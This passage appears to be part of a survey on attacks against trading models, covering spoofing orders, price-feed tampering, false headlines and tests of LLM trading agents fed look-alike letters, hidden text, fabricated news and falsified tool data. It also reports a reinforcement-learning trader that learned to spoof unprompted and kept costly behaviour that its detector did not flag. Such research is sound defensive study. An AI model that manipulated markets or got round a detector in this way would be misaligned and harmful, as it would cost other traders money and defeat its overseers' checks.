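The sum runs over many past minutes *x*ᵢ, but the orders *a* are the same for all of them. The prediction the attacker wants, *t*, such as "down", replaces the correct answer. *T*(*a*) measures how large the orders are compared with the rest of the book, and *γ* sets how heavily to penalise that size. If these orders work on enough past minutes, they may work on a future one the attacker hasn't seen.

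The researchers tried such orders on later Ford data and counted how often a correct prediction changed to the attacker's target. Orders designed against the ordinary neural network succeeded 36% of the time against that network, 12% against the linear model and 40% against the LSTM. They added about 0.8% to the book. The 40% is surprising because the LSTM had seemed the hardest of the three to attack directly. That was probably because it gave the optimiser poor guidance about which orders to try, rather than because it was robust.

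The optimisation also produced spoofing, although its formulas contained no description of the tactic and were not designed to imitate it. In one example, it placed most of its orders at the edges of the visible book, as a human spoofer would. The reusable orders created a brief false dip or peak in the average price, which the models predicted would reverse.

### Tampering with the price feed

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, studied an attacker who alters prices on their way from a broker to a trading program, without placing any orders. The attacker either breaks into the connection or controls the broker. The models in the study used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would be higher or lower five minutes later, and were correct about two-thirds of the time.

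The researchers calculated one small pattern of price changes for each stock and model from three days of data in January 2018, then added it to prices over the following six weeks. The pattern averaged 0.02% of the share price, or about 4 cents on a $141 share. With the pattern added, the models predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases. Prices actually rose in half of the test cases, so a model with evenly balanced errors would have predicted a rise about half the time without the pattern. Random changes of the same size changed the share of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points.

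The attack worked least well in the fifth week, when the market fell sharply. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a pattern calculated from normal trading is less effective at making a model predict a rise during a sell-off. Distribution shift can therefore weaken an attack as well as a model. This was only one week, but it counts against the idea that an attacker could prepare such a pattern in advance and use it in the next crash.

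A pattern designed for one model also fooled the other two more than 93% of the time. But the researchers point out that all three used the same code to prepare their data. Firms that copy the same open-source program might share weaknesses in this way, and would probably share fewer if they built their own.

Wrong predictions don't necessarily lose money. Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026), in *SAMLAF*, summarise a 2025 study with Laskov that measured the effect on profits. Their trading program used an LSTM to predict next-day prices for 38 stocks and earned 25% in a simulation on about two years of real prices. The attacker didn't know how the program worked and could slightly change the price of one stock on one day. The researchers repeated the attack for every day of the simulation.

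In one case, a tiny change in the prediction led the program to make a different trade, which changed what it held and could afford from then on. Returns ended below the original 25% in more than 60% of the tests. If small random disturbances were equally likely to help or hurt, about half of them would lower the final return, so the attacker has only a weak edge. The attacker also can't tell in advance on which days the attack will work.

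Newer forecasting models are also vulnerable. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacked a model trained on 360 large US stocks to forecast 20 days of prices from the previous 100. Small changes to past prices doubled the slope of its forecasts. Because the attacker had full access to the model, the result shows how sensitive the model is more than how easily an outsider could exploit it.

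There is still little research on the subject. Apruzzese and Rizvani's team screened more than 7,000 papers from leading venues and 390 from a wider search, and found only five on weaknesses specific to machine learning in trading systems.

### What changes in a live market

A deceptive order can be filled, unlike a false price in a hacked feed. Goldblum and colleagues assumed that the attacker's order was filled as soon as any trade took place at its price. Under that assumption, the attacker's average cost was less than a dollar, because prices rose about as often as they fell. The attacker could still lose money on individual attacks. If $24,000 of buy orders for Ford were all filled, the attacker would own about 2,700 shares and lose $27 for each cent that the price fell.

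Sarao's record suggests that a spoofer can keep the risk of being filled low. Of the 135 large orders he placed by hand on the afternoon of the crash, 132 ended without a trade. That risk is therefore a weaker protection against spoofing than it first appears, at least in a busy futures market.

The bigger limitation of these experiments is that they leave out other traders' reactions. Goldblum and colleagues added orders to a recording from 2019, in which everyone else's orders stayed the same. In a live market, the first false order might cause others to sell, cancel or place orders ahead of it, and the rest of the minute would then differ from the recording. These reactions could ruin the attack or strengthen it, as happened when programs followed Sarao's orders.

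Nehemya and colleagues argued that false orders would work only in thinly traded stocks, because a busy order book can change completely before the attacker has finished. Goldblum and colleagues found their attacks easiest on Ford and General Electric, which traded more heavily than Nvidia. But they used recorded market data, which couldn't change in response to the false orders, so their result doesn't refute the argument.

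The models in both 2020 studies also made predictions without placing trades. A firm's trading rules might filter out a weak signal or cap the position size. The attacks could still do harm, but whether fooling a model leads to profitable fraud remains largely untested outside simulations and criminal cases.

### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to have the model use only orders at the best bid and ask. The imbalance measure that Cartea and colleagues used does this, so Sarao's layers, which sat several ticks away, wouldn't have moved it. But the model then loses any information in the rest of the book, and a spoofer can adapt, as Sarao did when he made about $3.2 million with methods that put false orders at or near the best price.

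Ignoring very new orders would have given only limited protection against Sarao's layered orders. On 6 May he changed or replaced his five or six orders more than 19,000 times in 143 minutes, or about once every two and a half seconds for each order. Even if every change had counted as a new order, a filter that ignored orders less than one second old would often have let them through. Most E-mini traders couldn't have applied such a filter anyway, because the exchange showed only the total at each price.

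The same false order can also have opposite effects on different inputs. Suppose traders are bidding for 10,000 shares at $9.00 and offering 10,000 at $9.02. A false sell order for 2,000 shares at $9.02 lowers the imbalance to −0.09, which looks like selling pressure, but raises the size-weighted average price from $9.0100 to $9.0109. An attacker who doesn't know which input a firm uses may push its model in the wrong direction, so firms are somewhat safer if they don't all read the book the same way.

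More recently, Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much a particular order could mislead others. They used data on individual orders from cryptocurrency exchanges. Their neural network uses each new order's size and distance from the best price to predict the next price movements, which keeps the information in distant orders.

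Another approach, adversarial training, trains a model on examples of the attack labeled with the correct answers. Nehemya and colleagues tried it on their own models. When altered prices made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of cases in which the attack produced a predicted rise fell from over 90% to about 70%. But accuracy on unaltered data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. Since guessing would score 50%, retraining removed about half of the attack's effect but also about half of the model's edge over guessing. Few firms would accept that tradeoff unless they expected frequent attacks. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) applies the same idea but trains on generated market data.

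Detectors look for the attack without changing the trading model. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on the exact pattern they were meant to catch, an advantage no real defender would have. One failed, and the other raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Luszczynski's attack reduced a detector's accuracy to 57%. Comparing prices from several brokers is simpler and should expose a tampered feed, but it requires paying for extra subscriptions, and small timing differences between brokers cause false alarms. It does not help against spoofing.

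Spoofing detectors can do far better in simulation. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, built an artificial market of about 1,000 simple traders and added a program designed to spoof. The other traders could react to the false orders, which made the test more realistic than adding orders to a recording. The detector examined 20 consecutive actions by the same trader, noting whether each was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buy or sell side. The version Byrd chose for the later experiments missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms on roughly half a million sequences kept out of training.

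Spoofing would be much harder to detect in real markets. The detector had to recognise one spoofing program among traders with a few simple strategies, and the type of action alone was almost enough to identify the spoofer. Honest traders also cancel orders, and on the CFTC's example days, other traders cancelled up to 49% of large orders without any trade. The detector also needs to know which actions came from the same trader, and public data don't include this. An exchange or broker could run it, and so could a firm checking its own programs, but a program that reads only the public order book could not.

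### Programs that learn to spoof unprompted

Firms have reason to check their own programs, because a program can start spoofing even if no one designed it to. The danger is greatest with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn the most reward. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning in *Learning Unfair Trading* to study what encourages traders to manipulate markets.

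Byrd replaced the deliberate spoofer in the simulated market with a program that learned only to maximise profit. It could buy, sell, place orders just below the current price and cancel them. The table compares average daily results. The third column is the combined result of the ten traders that used the order book to predict prices, calculated from Byrd's averages. The last column is the detector's score, from 0 for honest trading to 1 for spoofing.

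| Program | Its profit | Result for the ten book readers | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rule | $517 | −$13,000 | 0.000 |
| Learner that can't cancel orders | $405 | −$14,000 | 0.000 |
| Learner that can cancel orders | $61,764 | −$7.02 million | 0.755 |
| The same learner, guided by the detector | $21,871 | −$768,000 | 0.043 |

In this market, the learner that could cancel orders discovered spoofing on its own. It gained less than 1% of what the traders that read the order book lost, and almost all the rest went to the 1,000 traders that ignored the book. A regulator who looked only at a spoofer's profit could therefore badly underestimate the harm.

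Byrd then used the detector to discourage the learner from spoofing. One method multiplied the profit from a trade by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. The method in the table made actions less likely if they would make the recent sequence resemble spoofing. Both methods lowered the score sharply, and Byrd concluded that the guided learner earned a good profit without spoofing.

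That conclusion is doubtful. The guided learner still made about 40 times as much as the honest programs, and the book readers lost about 60 times as much to it as to the fixed honest rule. The learner may have found a legitimate strategy that is very expensive for the book readers, or a way to mislead them that was absent from the detector's training data. Byrd defines spoofing as a high detector score and acknowledges that the guidance can prevent only what the detector recognises. Preventing the learner from cancelling orders avoided the problem, but a market maker has to be able to cancel.

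Cartea and colleagues approached the question mathematically, so that the answer wouldn't depend on one learning method. In their model, a market maker's program earns money from trading but is penalized for holding too many shares. When it has shares to sell, a large buy order would tilt the book and attract buyers, making its sell order more likely to trade. But someone might fill the buy order first, leaving the program with even more shares. Spoofing is the best strategy if the better chance of selling outweighs that risk.

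The model predicts that programs spoof more if they tolerate larger holdings, and less when the gap between bid and ask is narrow. For every Nasdaq stock they tested, the researchers found some level of tolerance at which a program would learn to spoof. Sometimes the program even benefits when its spoof order is filled, because the imbalance in the order book helps it resell quickly. Two programs that learn while trading against each other can also end up coordinating their spoofing. These results assume that other traders keep responding to the imbalance as they did in the data, but they might stop if spoofing became common.

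A simple remedy is to make spoofing unprofitable. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, modelled an investor who weighs the gains from spoofing against the expected fine, and found that higher fines reduce spoofing. A learning program responds to a fine only if its designer includes one in the reward. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, and Byrd notes that under CFTC guidance reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing. A firm whose program learned to spoof without its knowledge might therefore not have broken the law, and the expected fine its designer should include could be close to zero.

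## False headlines: the hacked AP tweet of 2013 and the tariff report of April 2025

Someone who publishes a false headline can move several markets at once without placing any orders, whereas a spoofer has to place real orders and may have them filled.

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) news agency's Twitter account. At 1:07 pm New York time they posted that two explosions had hit the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. The Dow fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%, and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Newsday (2013) reported that the S&P 500 lost 14 points and regained them in about five seconds. Other reports from the day said the fall and recovery took three or four minutes.

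Comparing the prices of related assets would have been useful on 6 May 2010, but it would not have exposed this small flash crash. AP (2013) reported that oil fell too, and that the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped as traders moved money into safer assets. A real attack would probably have had the same effects. Traders in all these markets were reacting to one tweet, so the agreement between prices was no evidence that the tweet was true.

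AP's news wire, the service it sends to other media, was a better check. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* noted that the false message never appeared there. A program that traded on AP's tweets only when the wire carried the same story would not have traded on the false one. Its operator would have had to pay for a subscription, and the program would have reacted later whenever a genuine tweet came out before the wire story.

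A program that rated headlines by their source would have trusted the hacked tweet, since nearly everything AP posts is true. But AP's general accuracy is weak evidence for a claim this unusual. Suppose real explosions at the White House happen once in 50 years, and hackers use a big news account to invent something similar once in five years. Then only one such tweet in 11 would be true.

### How the tariff report spread

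The false report of 7 April 2025 was much more believable. President Donald Trump had announced tariffs on imports from most countries on 2 April, and share prices had fallen sharply since. At about 8:30 on Monday morning, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide."

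More than an hour and a half later, a headline claimed that Hassett had confirmed Trump was considering a tariff pause for every country except China. Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (2025) and CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) traced how the headline spread.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
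| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts the headline |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers, posts it |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | Presenters on CNBC, a business television channel, read it out, and a banner follows |
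| 10:19 | Reuters sends an alert citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports a White House denial |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies the report |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its alert |

US shares gained about $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 (GBH, 2025). The Dow had been down about 1,700 points early that morning. It swung to a gain of more than 800, then to a loss of 629 after the denial (AP, *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*, 2025). The S&P 500 moved by 8% in about half an hour but closed only 0.2% lower (Axios, *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*, 2025).

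Nobody has established where the headline came from. Hammer Capital later wrote that trading desks were already sending it around at 10:09, and called it a misreading of the Fox interview. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, gave the Wall Street Journal a similar account of the timing. The people running Walter Bloomberg then found the headline in a post by another account and decided it must be credible, partly because the market was moving.

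So the rally helped spread the headline that was pushing prices higher, in a positive feedback loop that included news reports. CNBC's presenters were also looking for a reason for the rally when they found the headline, and Reuters relied on CNBC.

A program that counted outlets would have assigned the headline a higher probability of being true each time another outlet carried it. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that Hassett made the remark, and that an outlet is five times as likely to carry the headline if he did. One outlet raises the probability to 56%. Four outlets that each checked independently would raise it above 99%, but if three of them copied the first, it should stay at 56%.

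### The real pause two days later

On Wednesday 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day pause on many of the new tariffs and raised the rate on Chinese imports to 125%. The S&P 500 closed up 9.5%, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Dow surges 2,900 points after Trump announces 90-day tariff pause* (2025).

Monday's false headline described Wednesday's policy fairly well. A language model that read the headline on Monday and judged a pause plausible would have been right about the policy, but wrong to conclude that Hassett had announced anything. A trading program needs to estimate separately how likely an event is and whether the report of it is true. Only the first estimate depends much on how sensible the headline sounds.

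The size of the jump would not have helped much either in telling Monday's false report from Wednesday's real announcement. The Dow was up 2,476 points at 1:35 pm on Wednesday, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Stocks soar as Trump announces 90-day tariff pause*. Monday's swing from low to high was about 2,500 points, although prices had begun to recover before the headline appeared. Watching prices after the first minute would have been misleading on Monday, because they kept rising for most of the next ten minutes. In 2013 they had turned back within a few minutes, so a program trained on that episode to ignore only the first minute would have bought on the false tariff news.

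Checking the original source would have distinguished Monday's false headline from Wednesday's real announcement. Wednesday's announcement was on Trump's own social media account, where anyone could read it. Monday's headline attributed its claim to Hassett but cited no interview or document, and a search of that morning's transcripts would have turned up his noncommittal answer. A program with a live transcript feed could have made that comparison in seconds. A remark attributed to a private meeting would have been harder to check, because the lack of a transcript would not show that the remark was false.

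### When the official account is wrong

Official channels are not always reliable. On 10 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's official X account announced that the US Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Nearly a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait, and the fighting had almost closed it. The post disappeared within minutes, and the White House confirmed that no escort had taken place. The Energy Department told the news agency AFP that its staff had put the wrong caption on a video.

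*The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that US crude oil fell by as much as 19%. At 1:40 pm it was still about 14% below Monday's settlement price, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). The post didn't cause all of this fall, since prices were already declining, according to Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026). Trump had suggested the day before that the war was nearly over. NOTUS, a news site, reported later that week that oil futures had struggled to rebound. A price can stay down after a false report if other news is also pushing it down, so a lasting fall doesn't prove that the report was true.

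Checking the official account would have made a program more confident in the false claim that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker. Checking with another knowledgeable source helped. A Fox News correspondent quickly contradicted the post, citing military sources, while Bloomberg at first reported the escort based on the post alone, according to Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker*. Few trading programs can consult military sources. They could have used ship-tracking data instead, but it was a poor substitute that week because many vessels had switched off their transponders.

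The parties to an event sometimes disagree about whether it happened. Later in March, Trump announced productive talks with Iran, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell 10.9% that day. AP's *Stocks rally and oil sinks* reported that Iran denied any talks had taken place. A program that checked a second official source could detect that the claim was disputed, but could not determine who was right.

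The closest 2026 case involving AI-generated images began on 30 August, when Trump posted video of explosions on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, and wrote that it was "being blown to smithereens". Stewart and Lawder reported for Reuters that detection software had found the footage was probably synthetic. That finding didn't settle whether anyone had bombed the island, because a fake video can accompany a real event. Hours after the post there was still no evidence of an attack, and Al-Monitor (2026) later confirmed that none had happened.

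The video's effect on prices is unclear. *Trump threatens to blow Kharg Island ‘to smithereens’* (Edwards, 2026) put Brent at $91 a barrel the next morning, up from a low of $87 in the previous 24 hours, but in that time the two countries had also exchanged real strikes for the first time since July, and a tanker had reportedly hit mines in the strait. The effect is easier to isolate in an example from May 2023, when a faked photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and the S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% before rebounding. Bloomberg's *Fake AI photo of Pentagon blast spooks market* (2023) called it possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. The Hormuz post, apparently an ordinary human mistake, preceded a far bigger fall.

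### What a minute of checking costs

Suppose a fund's shares trade at 100 when good news appears. If the news is true, the price will settle at 108, and if it is false, the price will return to 100. By the time a program can read the headline and buy, the price is 102. Sixty seconds later it is 104, whether or not the news is true.

Buying at once earns 6 a share on true news and loses 2 on false news. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, the expected profit is 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*). A program that spends the minute on a perfect check buys only when the news is true and then earns 4 a share, so its expected profit is 4*p*. The last column of the table is for a more realistic check, which confirms 80% of true reports and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. Its expected profit is 0.8 × 4*p* − 0.1 × 4(1 − *p*).

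| Probability that the report is true | Buy at once | Wait for a perfect check | Wait for a realistic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.20 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 3.60 | 2.80 | 2.12 |
| 90% | 5.20 | 3.60 | 2.84 |

With a perfect check, waiting is better than buying at once when *p*, the probability that the news is true, is below *L* / (*L* + *c*). Here *L* is the loss from buying at once on false news, and *c* is the profit lost by waiting when the news is true. Both are 2 in this example, so the threshold is 50%. The size of the possible profit doesn't affect the threshold, as long as some profit is left after the one-minute wait. With the realistic check, the threshold falls to about 36%, and when only one report in ten is true, the best choice is not to trade.

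The cost of waiting also depends on other traders. If rivals buy immediately and push the price up by 5 during the minute instead of 2, the threshold with a perfect check drops from 50% to 29%. Each firm then has more reason to skip the check because the others are skipping it. A firm can also buy a quarter of its intended position at once and the rest after confirmation. On these assumptions, splitting the purchase never does better on average than the better of buying everything at once or waiting for confirmation, but it reduces the worst loss.

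A program's default action when it finds neither a confirmation nor a denial matters as much as how long it waits. On 7 April 2025 the first reported White House denial came 22 minutes after Hammer Capital's post, so a program that bought unless somebody denied the news within 60 seconds would have bought, while one that first had to find the original statement would not have. On Wednesday 9 April the second program would have found Trump's post and bought at a somewhat higher price than the fastest buyers. It could still have profited, since even someone who bought the Dow at 1:35 pm gained more than 400 points by the close.

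### People or programs

The evidence that news-reading algorithms caused these moves is thin. Kirilenko and colleagues could identify the accounts that traded in the 2010 crash, but the press reports on these two events don't. The speed of the 2013 fall suggests that programs were involved, but some of them may never have processed the tweet. Price alone can trigger a stop order or a market maker's program that withdraws its bids when prices drop.

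In 2025, prices began to rise two minutes before the earliest X post that reporters have found, so programs reading X probably didn't start the rally, unless they saw an earlier post that nobody has traced. The Reuters alert didn't start it either, because it came after the ten minutes in which shares gained $2.4 trillion. Messages between people on trading desks would explain this timing better, and both X accounts gave roughly that explanation, although they had an interest in blaming someone else. Market Index's *How a False X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* (2025) judged that funds and other institutions probably drove the rally in a thin market. That is also a guess, and it leaves open whether people or programs placed the orders.

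None of the reports on either event describes an LLM agent trading on the false news. In the laboratory, however, *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that a single invented article could change the forecasts of LLM-based systems, including those about shares.

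## Language-model trading agents tested with manipulated news and data

Researchers can run one trading system twice in simulation on the same market history, once with true information and once with false, and compare the trades. The results matter to ordinary investors as well as banks. Robinhood, a US broker that lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts, had reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

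### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading program with two inputs. A neural network used the last 50 days of prices to forecast each share's price for the next day. A language model matched each headline to a company and rated it from −1 for bad news to +1 for good news, and the program averaged these ratings over seven days. It then combined the two inputs:

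score = *w*ₚ × forecast price change + *w*ₙ × average news rating.

The two weights added up to one. The program bought a share if its score was above a set threshold, bet on its price falling if the score was equally far below zero, and otherwise held cash. Each position used a fixed fraction of the program's capital.

The researchers gave the program $1 million and ran it on the stocks of ten large US companies, including Nvidia, Tesla and Exxon, from February 2024 to April 2025, with trading costs included. It earned 7.9% using price forecasts alone. Adding headline ratings from FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, raised that to 19.22%.

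The attacker could alter headlines about one company on one day, in ways that readers would not notice. One method swapped letters in the company's name for near-identical ones from another alphabet, so the model could not tell which company the headline was about. The other added negative text that was invisible on the web page. The researchers reran the whole 14 months for every pairing of a company with a day on which it had headlines, altering only those headlines.

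Look-alike letters made FinBERT fail to identify the company in 99.1% of headlines and lowered the 14-month return by 3.67 percentage points on average. Hidden text reversed the rating of 65.6% of headlines and lowered the return by 3.18 points. In the worst case for both methods, altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 lowered the return by 17.7 points, eliminating nearly all of the program's profit.

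Some attacks raised the program's final return. Look-alike letters in Nvidia's headlines on 29 February, one day after the worst case, raised it by 4.58 points. On average, look-alike letters moved the return by 4.46 points in either direction. Together with the mean loss of 3.67 points, this implies that losses made up about 91% of the total movement and gains 9%. An attacker who picked a day at random would usually lower the return, but not always.

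Altering one day's headlines can affect a week of trades, partly because the ratings are averaged over seven days. On 1 August 2024, hidden text lowered the average rating of nine headlines about Nvidia from 0.50 to −0.89, which lowered the seven-day average by 0.20 for a full week.

Each changed trade then affects later ones. For example, the lower rating might stop the program from buying $100,000 of a share that goes on to rise 10%. If the program keeps the cash, it ends up with $10,000 less, so its later positions are smaller. If it buys a different share instead, the result of that trade also carries forward. After 14 months the two runs can hold quite different portfolios, although they received the same news on all other days.

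The size of the loss depends as much on this program as on the attack. The look-alike letters only removed one company's news for a day, as a broken news feed would. A program that loses an average of 3.67 points from such a small gap is fragile, and a sturdier one might lose far less. Tests with random, non-malicious gaps in the news would help separate the effect of the attack from the program's own fragility.

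The researchers also replaced FinBERT with nine other models. The table shows the results for some of them. The last two columns give the average size of the change in return, in percentage points, ignoring its direction.

| Model | Return with no attack | Change from look-alike letters | Change from hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA (finance model) | 19.5% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| FinBERT (finance model) | 19.2% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
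| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 3.8 | 3.9 |

OpenAI's o3 did best because it usually recognised the foreign letters and read the name correctly. But o3 Pro and the newer GPT-5 were both about four times as sensitive to these letters, so a newer or more expensive model is not reliably safer.

Choosing o3 over FinBERT would have cost 2.4 points of return in a period with no attack. In a period with a one-day attack using look-alike letters, o3 would have returned roughly 16.3% on average against FinBERT's 15.5%, a lead of only about 0.8 points. On these figures, o3 is worth choosing only if a firm expects an attack in more than about three out of four such periods. However, fourteen months is too short to establish that FinBERT earns more. A simple text filter might also protect FinBERT at almost no cost.

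The attacker also needs a way to change the headline, either at the publisher or on its way to the program. Rizvani and colleagues asked 27 people who work in finance and technology whether manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a wrong trade. A third called this very realistic, and just over half called it somewhat realistic. The survey didn't measure how often an attacker could get access to a headline.

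### False news, false prices and false account records

The language model in that program only rated headlines. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested agents in which the model also chose the trades. They compared a free-acting agent, which decides for itself what to look up and when to trade, with a fixed-sequence agent, which always analyses, then decides, then places an order. Each began with $5,000 and could trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks during October 2025.

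The free-acting agent returned 7.81% with no news and 11.59% with genuine news. When the researchers fed it invented stories of crises and breakthroughs but left prices unchanged, it returned 5.26%. That was 6.3 percentage points less than with genuine news, but only 2.6 points less than with no news.

The fixed-sequence agent returned 5.83% with false news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result, but they report no run of this agent with genuine news. Its undisturbed runs in their other experiments returned 0.91% and 0.99%, far less than it returned with false news. One month of returns is probably mostly luck, so the experiment cannot show how false news affected this agent's performance.

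With false news, the fixed-sequence agent's largest holding averaged 13% of its portfolio and peaked at 19%, while the free-acting agent's averaged 41% and peaked at 77%. The free-acting agent had concentrated its money slightly more with genuine news, peaking at 80%, so having news affected its concentration more than whether the news was true. The fixed-sequence agent also invested only 27% of its money on average, which limits both the damage from bad signals, true or false, and the gain from good ones.

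The fixed-sequence agent did much worse when the false information was about its own account. Yan and colleagues changed the holdings shown to each agent but not the real records. They showed the free-acting agent a holding of zero in a stock it owned, so it kept buying, and its return rose to 9.83% because the stock happened to go up. They showed the fixed-sequence agent a holding that never shrank, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, and the agent lost 61% of its money by building up a huge short position in a rising market.

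In another test, the researchers replaced the free-acting agent's price tool with a false one. It showed Microsoft and Apple down by about 60%, and the agent bought both. A day later the tool showed prices near their real level, and the agent sold everything for an apparent gain of about $3,000. On the third day the agent wrongly treated the Apple shares as still held. In a real market, nobody would have sold it Microsoft shares at $200 when others were paying about $520. Comparing the price paid on the first order with the tool's price would have exposed the fraud.

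These results come from one month, small accounts and an unnamed language model. The simulation also left out trading costs, which could change the ranking. When the researchers reversed the signals in the free-acting agent's instructions, it made 391 trades instead of 47 and still returned 0.89%. At a cost of $1 a trade, it would have lost about 7%.

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tested models with false prices. Twelve models traded cryptocurrencies on one clean version of historical data and three altered versions, with changes ranging from random noise to false signals aimed at popular trading rules. Seven models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 on every version. The researchers suspect that these models hardly traded or simply bought and held, so their steady scores may not show that they can resist manipulation.

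The five models that traded more actively scored 45 to 52 overall. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the best score on clean data, 62.7, but fell to 34.2 when the researchers added random noise. GPT-4o scored higher with the false signals than without them. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 stayed within 2.5 points across all four versions while still trading, which is the most encouraging result. But there were only six cryptocurrency tasks, so small differences mean little. A resistance score is also hard to interpret without the number of trades and the profit on clean data.

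### False news that anyone can read

An attacker may be able to manipulate a trading agent just by posting on public websites, without hidden text or access to the agent's tools. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this kind of attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent instructed to follow price trends. The agent received prices, technical indicators and news for each of 15 US shares, and chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares. The researchers added a fabricated item to the news and counted the attack as successful if the decision changed. The decision never changed in 150 runs with no false item, so chance does not explain the results.

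Fabricated information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, while text that tried to override its instructions changed it in only 14%. This is the reverse of what one would expect from many security tests, but it makes sense because the agent is instructed to act on bad news, and an order to abandon its task conflicts with its instructions.

Two short invented reports of wrongdoing by executives changed the agent's decision on all 15 shares every time. In a smaller test on one share, removing either the named source or the urgent wording from one such report cut its success rate from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same. The agent seems to have judged the report by how it sounded. A filter that blocked this style would stop many false reports, but also real breaking news, which has the same style.

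The attacks' success also depended on what the agent had planned to do. A false panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy, because the real indicators already supported buying. False reports about a company other than the one under consideration succeeded only 7% of the time, because the agent checked which company the news was about. It did not check whether the news was true. Adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the attack, but none of them contradicted the false report, and a denial from a real company might well have weakened the attack.

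The attacker controlled which way the agent traded, but this did not always lose the agent money, because the result depended on how share prices moved. The researchers also ran the agent for two months on six shares, with $10,000 of its own and up to $10,000 more in borrowing. A single false report left it slightly better off on average, by $30 after false good news and $125 after false bad news. Under a sustained campaign, false good news earned it $1,309 and false bad news cost it $309. Well over half of that gain came from one company, Micron, whose shares rose.

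This result is hard to reconcile with the average loss of 3.67 points that Rizvani and colleagues found after one altered day. Their simulation ran seven times as long, which gave the first changed trade more time to affect later ones, and their program held ten shares from a common pool of money. The comparison suggests that a single figure for what a false headline costs an LLM trader would be misleading.

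*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of financial misinformation and uses the target agent's responses to improve it. Wang and Saxena report in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the method succeeded in 26.67% of attempts on Bitcoin data. The lower figure may be due to the different agent and market as much as the method. One of AutoRedTrader's rewriting instructions keeps every name, number and event the same and changes only the tone, so checking the facts against the original article would find no errors.

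### Newer models and famous hoaxes

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Wang and Saxena tested in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Each model managed 300 shares and saw a series of market snapshots, some of which included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Given the report, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold every time, nearly always the whole holding. Luna never traded without a headline, so its sales were a response to the news.

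The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release that cost Emulex, a US technology company, $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions after the AP tweet of 2013 and the false Pentagon report of 2023. Luna almost always held its shares in these two tests and usually replied that the claim needed confirmation. After a fake 2022 tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97% of decisions, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none.

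In the AP test, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when the tweet kept its original wording, which named Barack Obama. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the researchers wrote "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. The difference apparently arose because the event was in Gemini's training data. Testing only with famous hoaxes can therefore greatly overstate a model's resistance to new ones.

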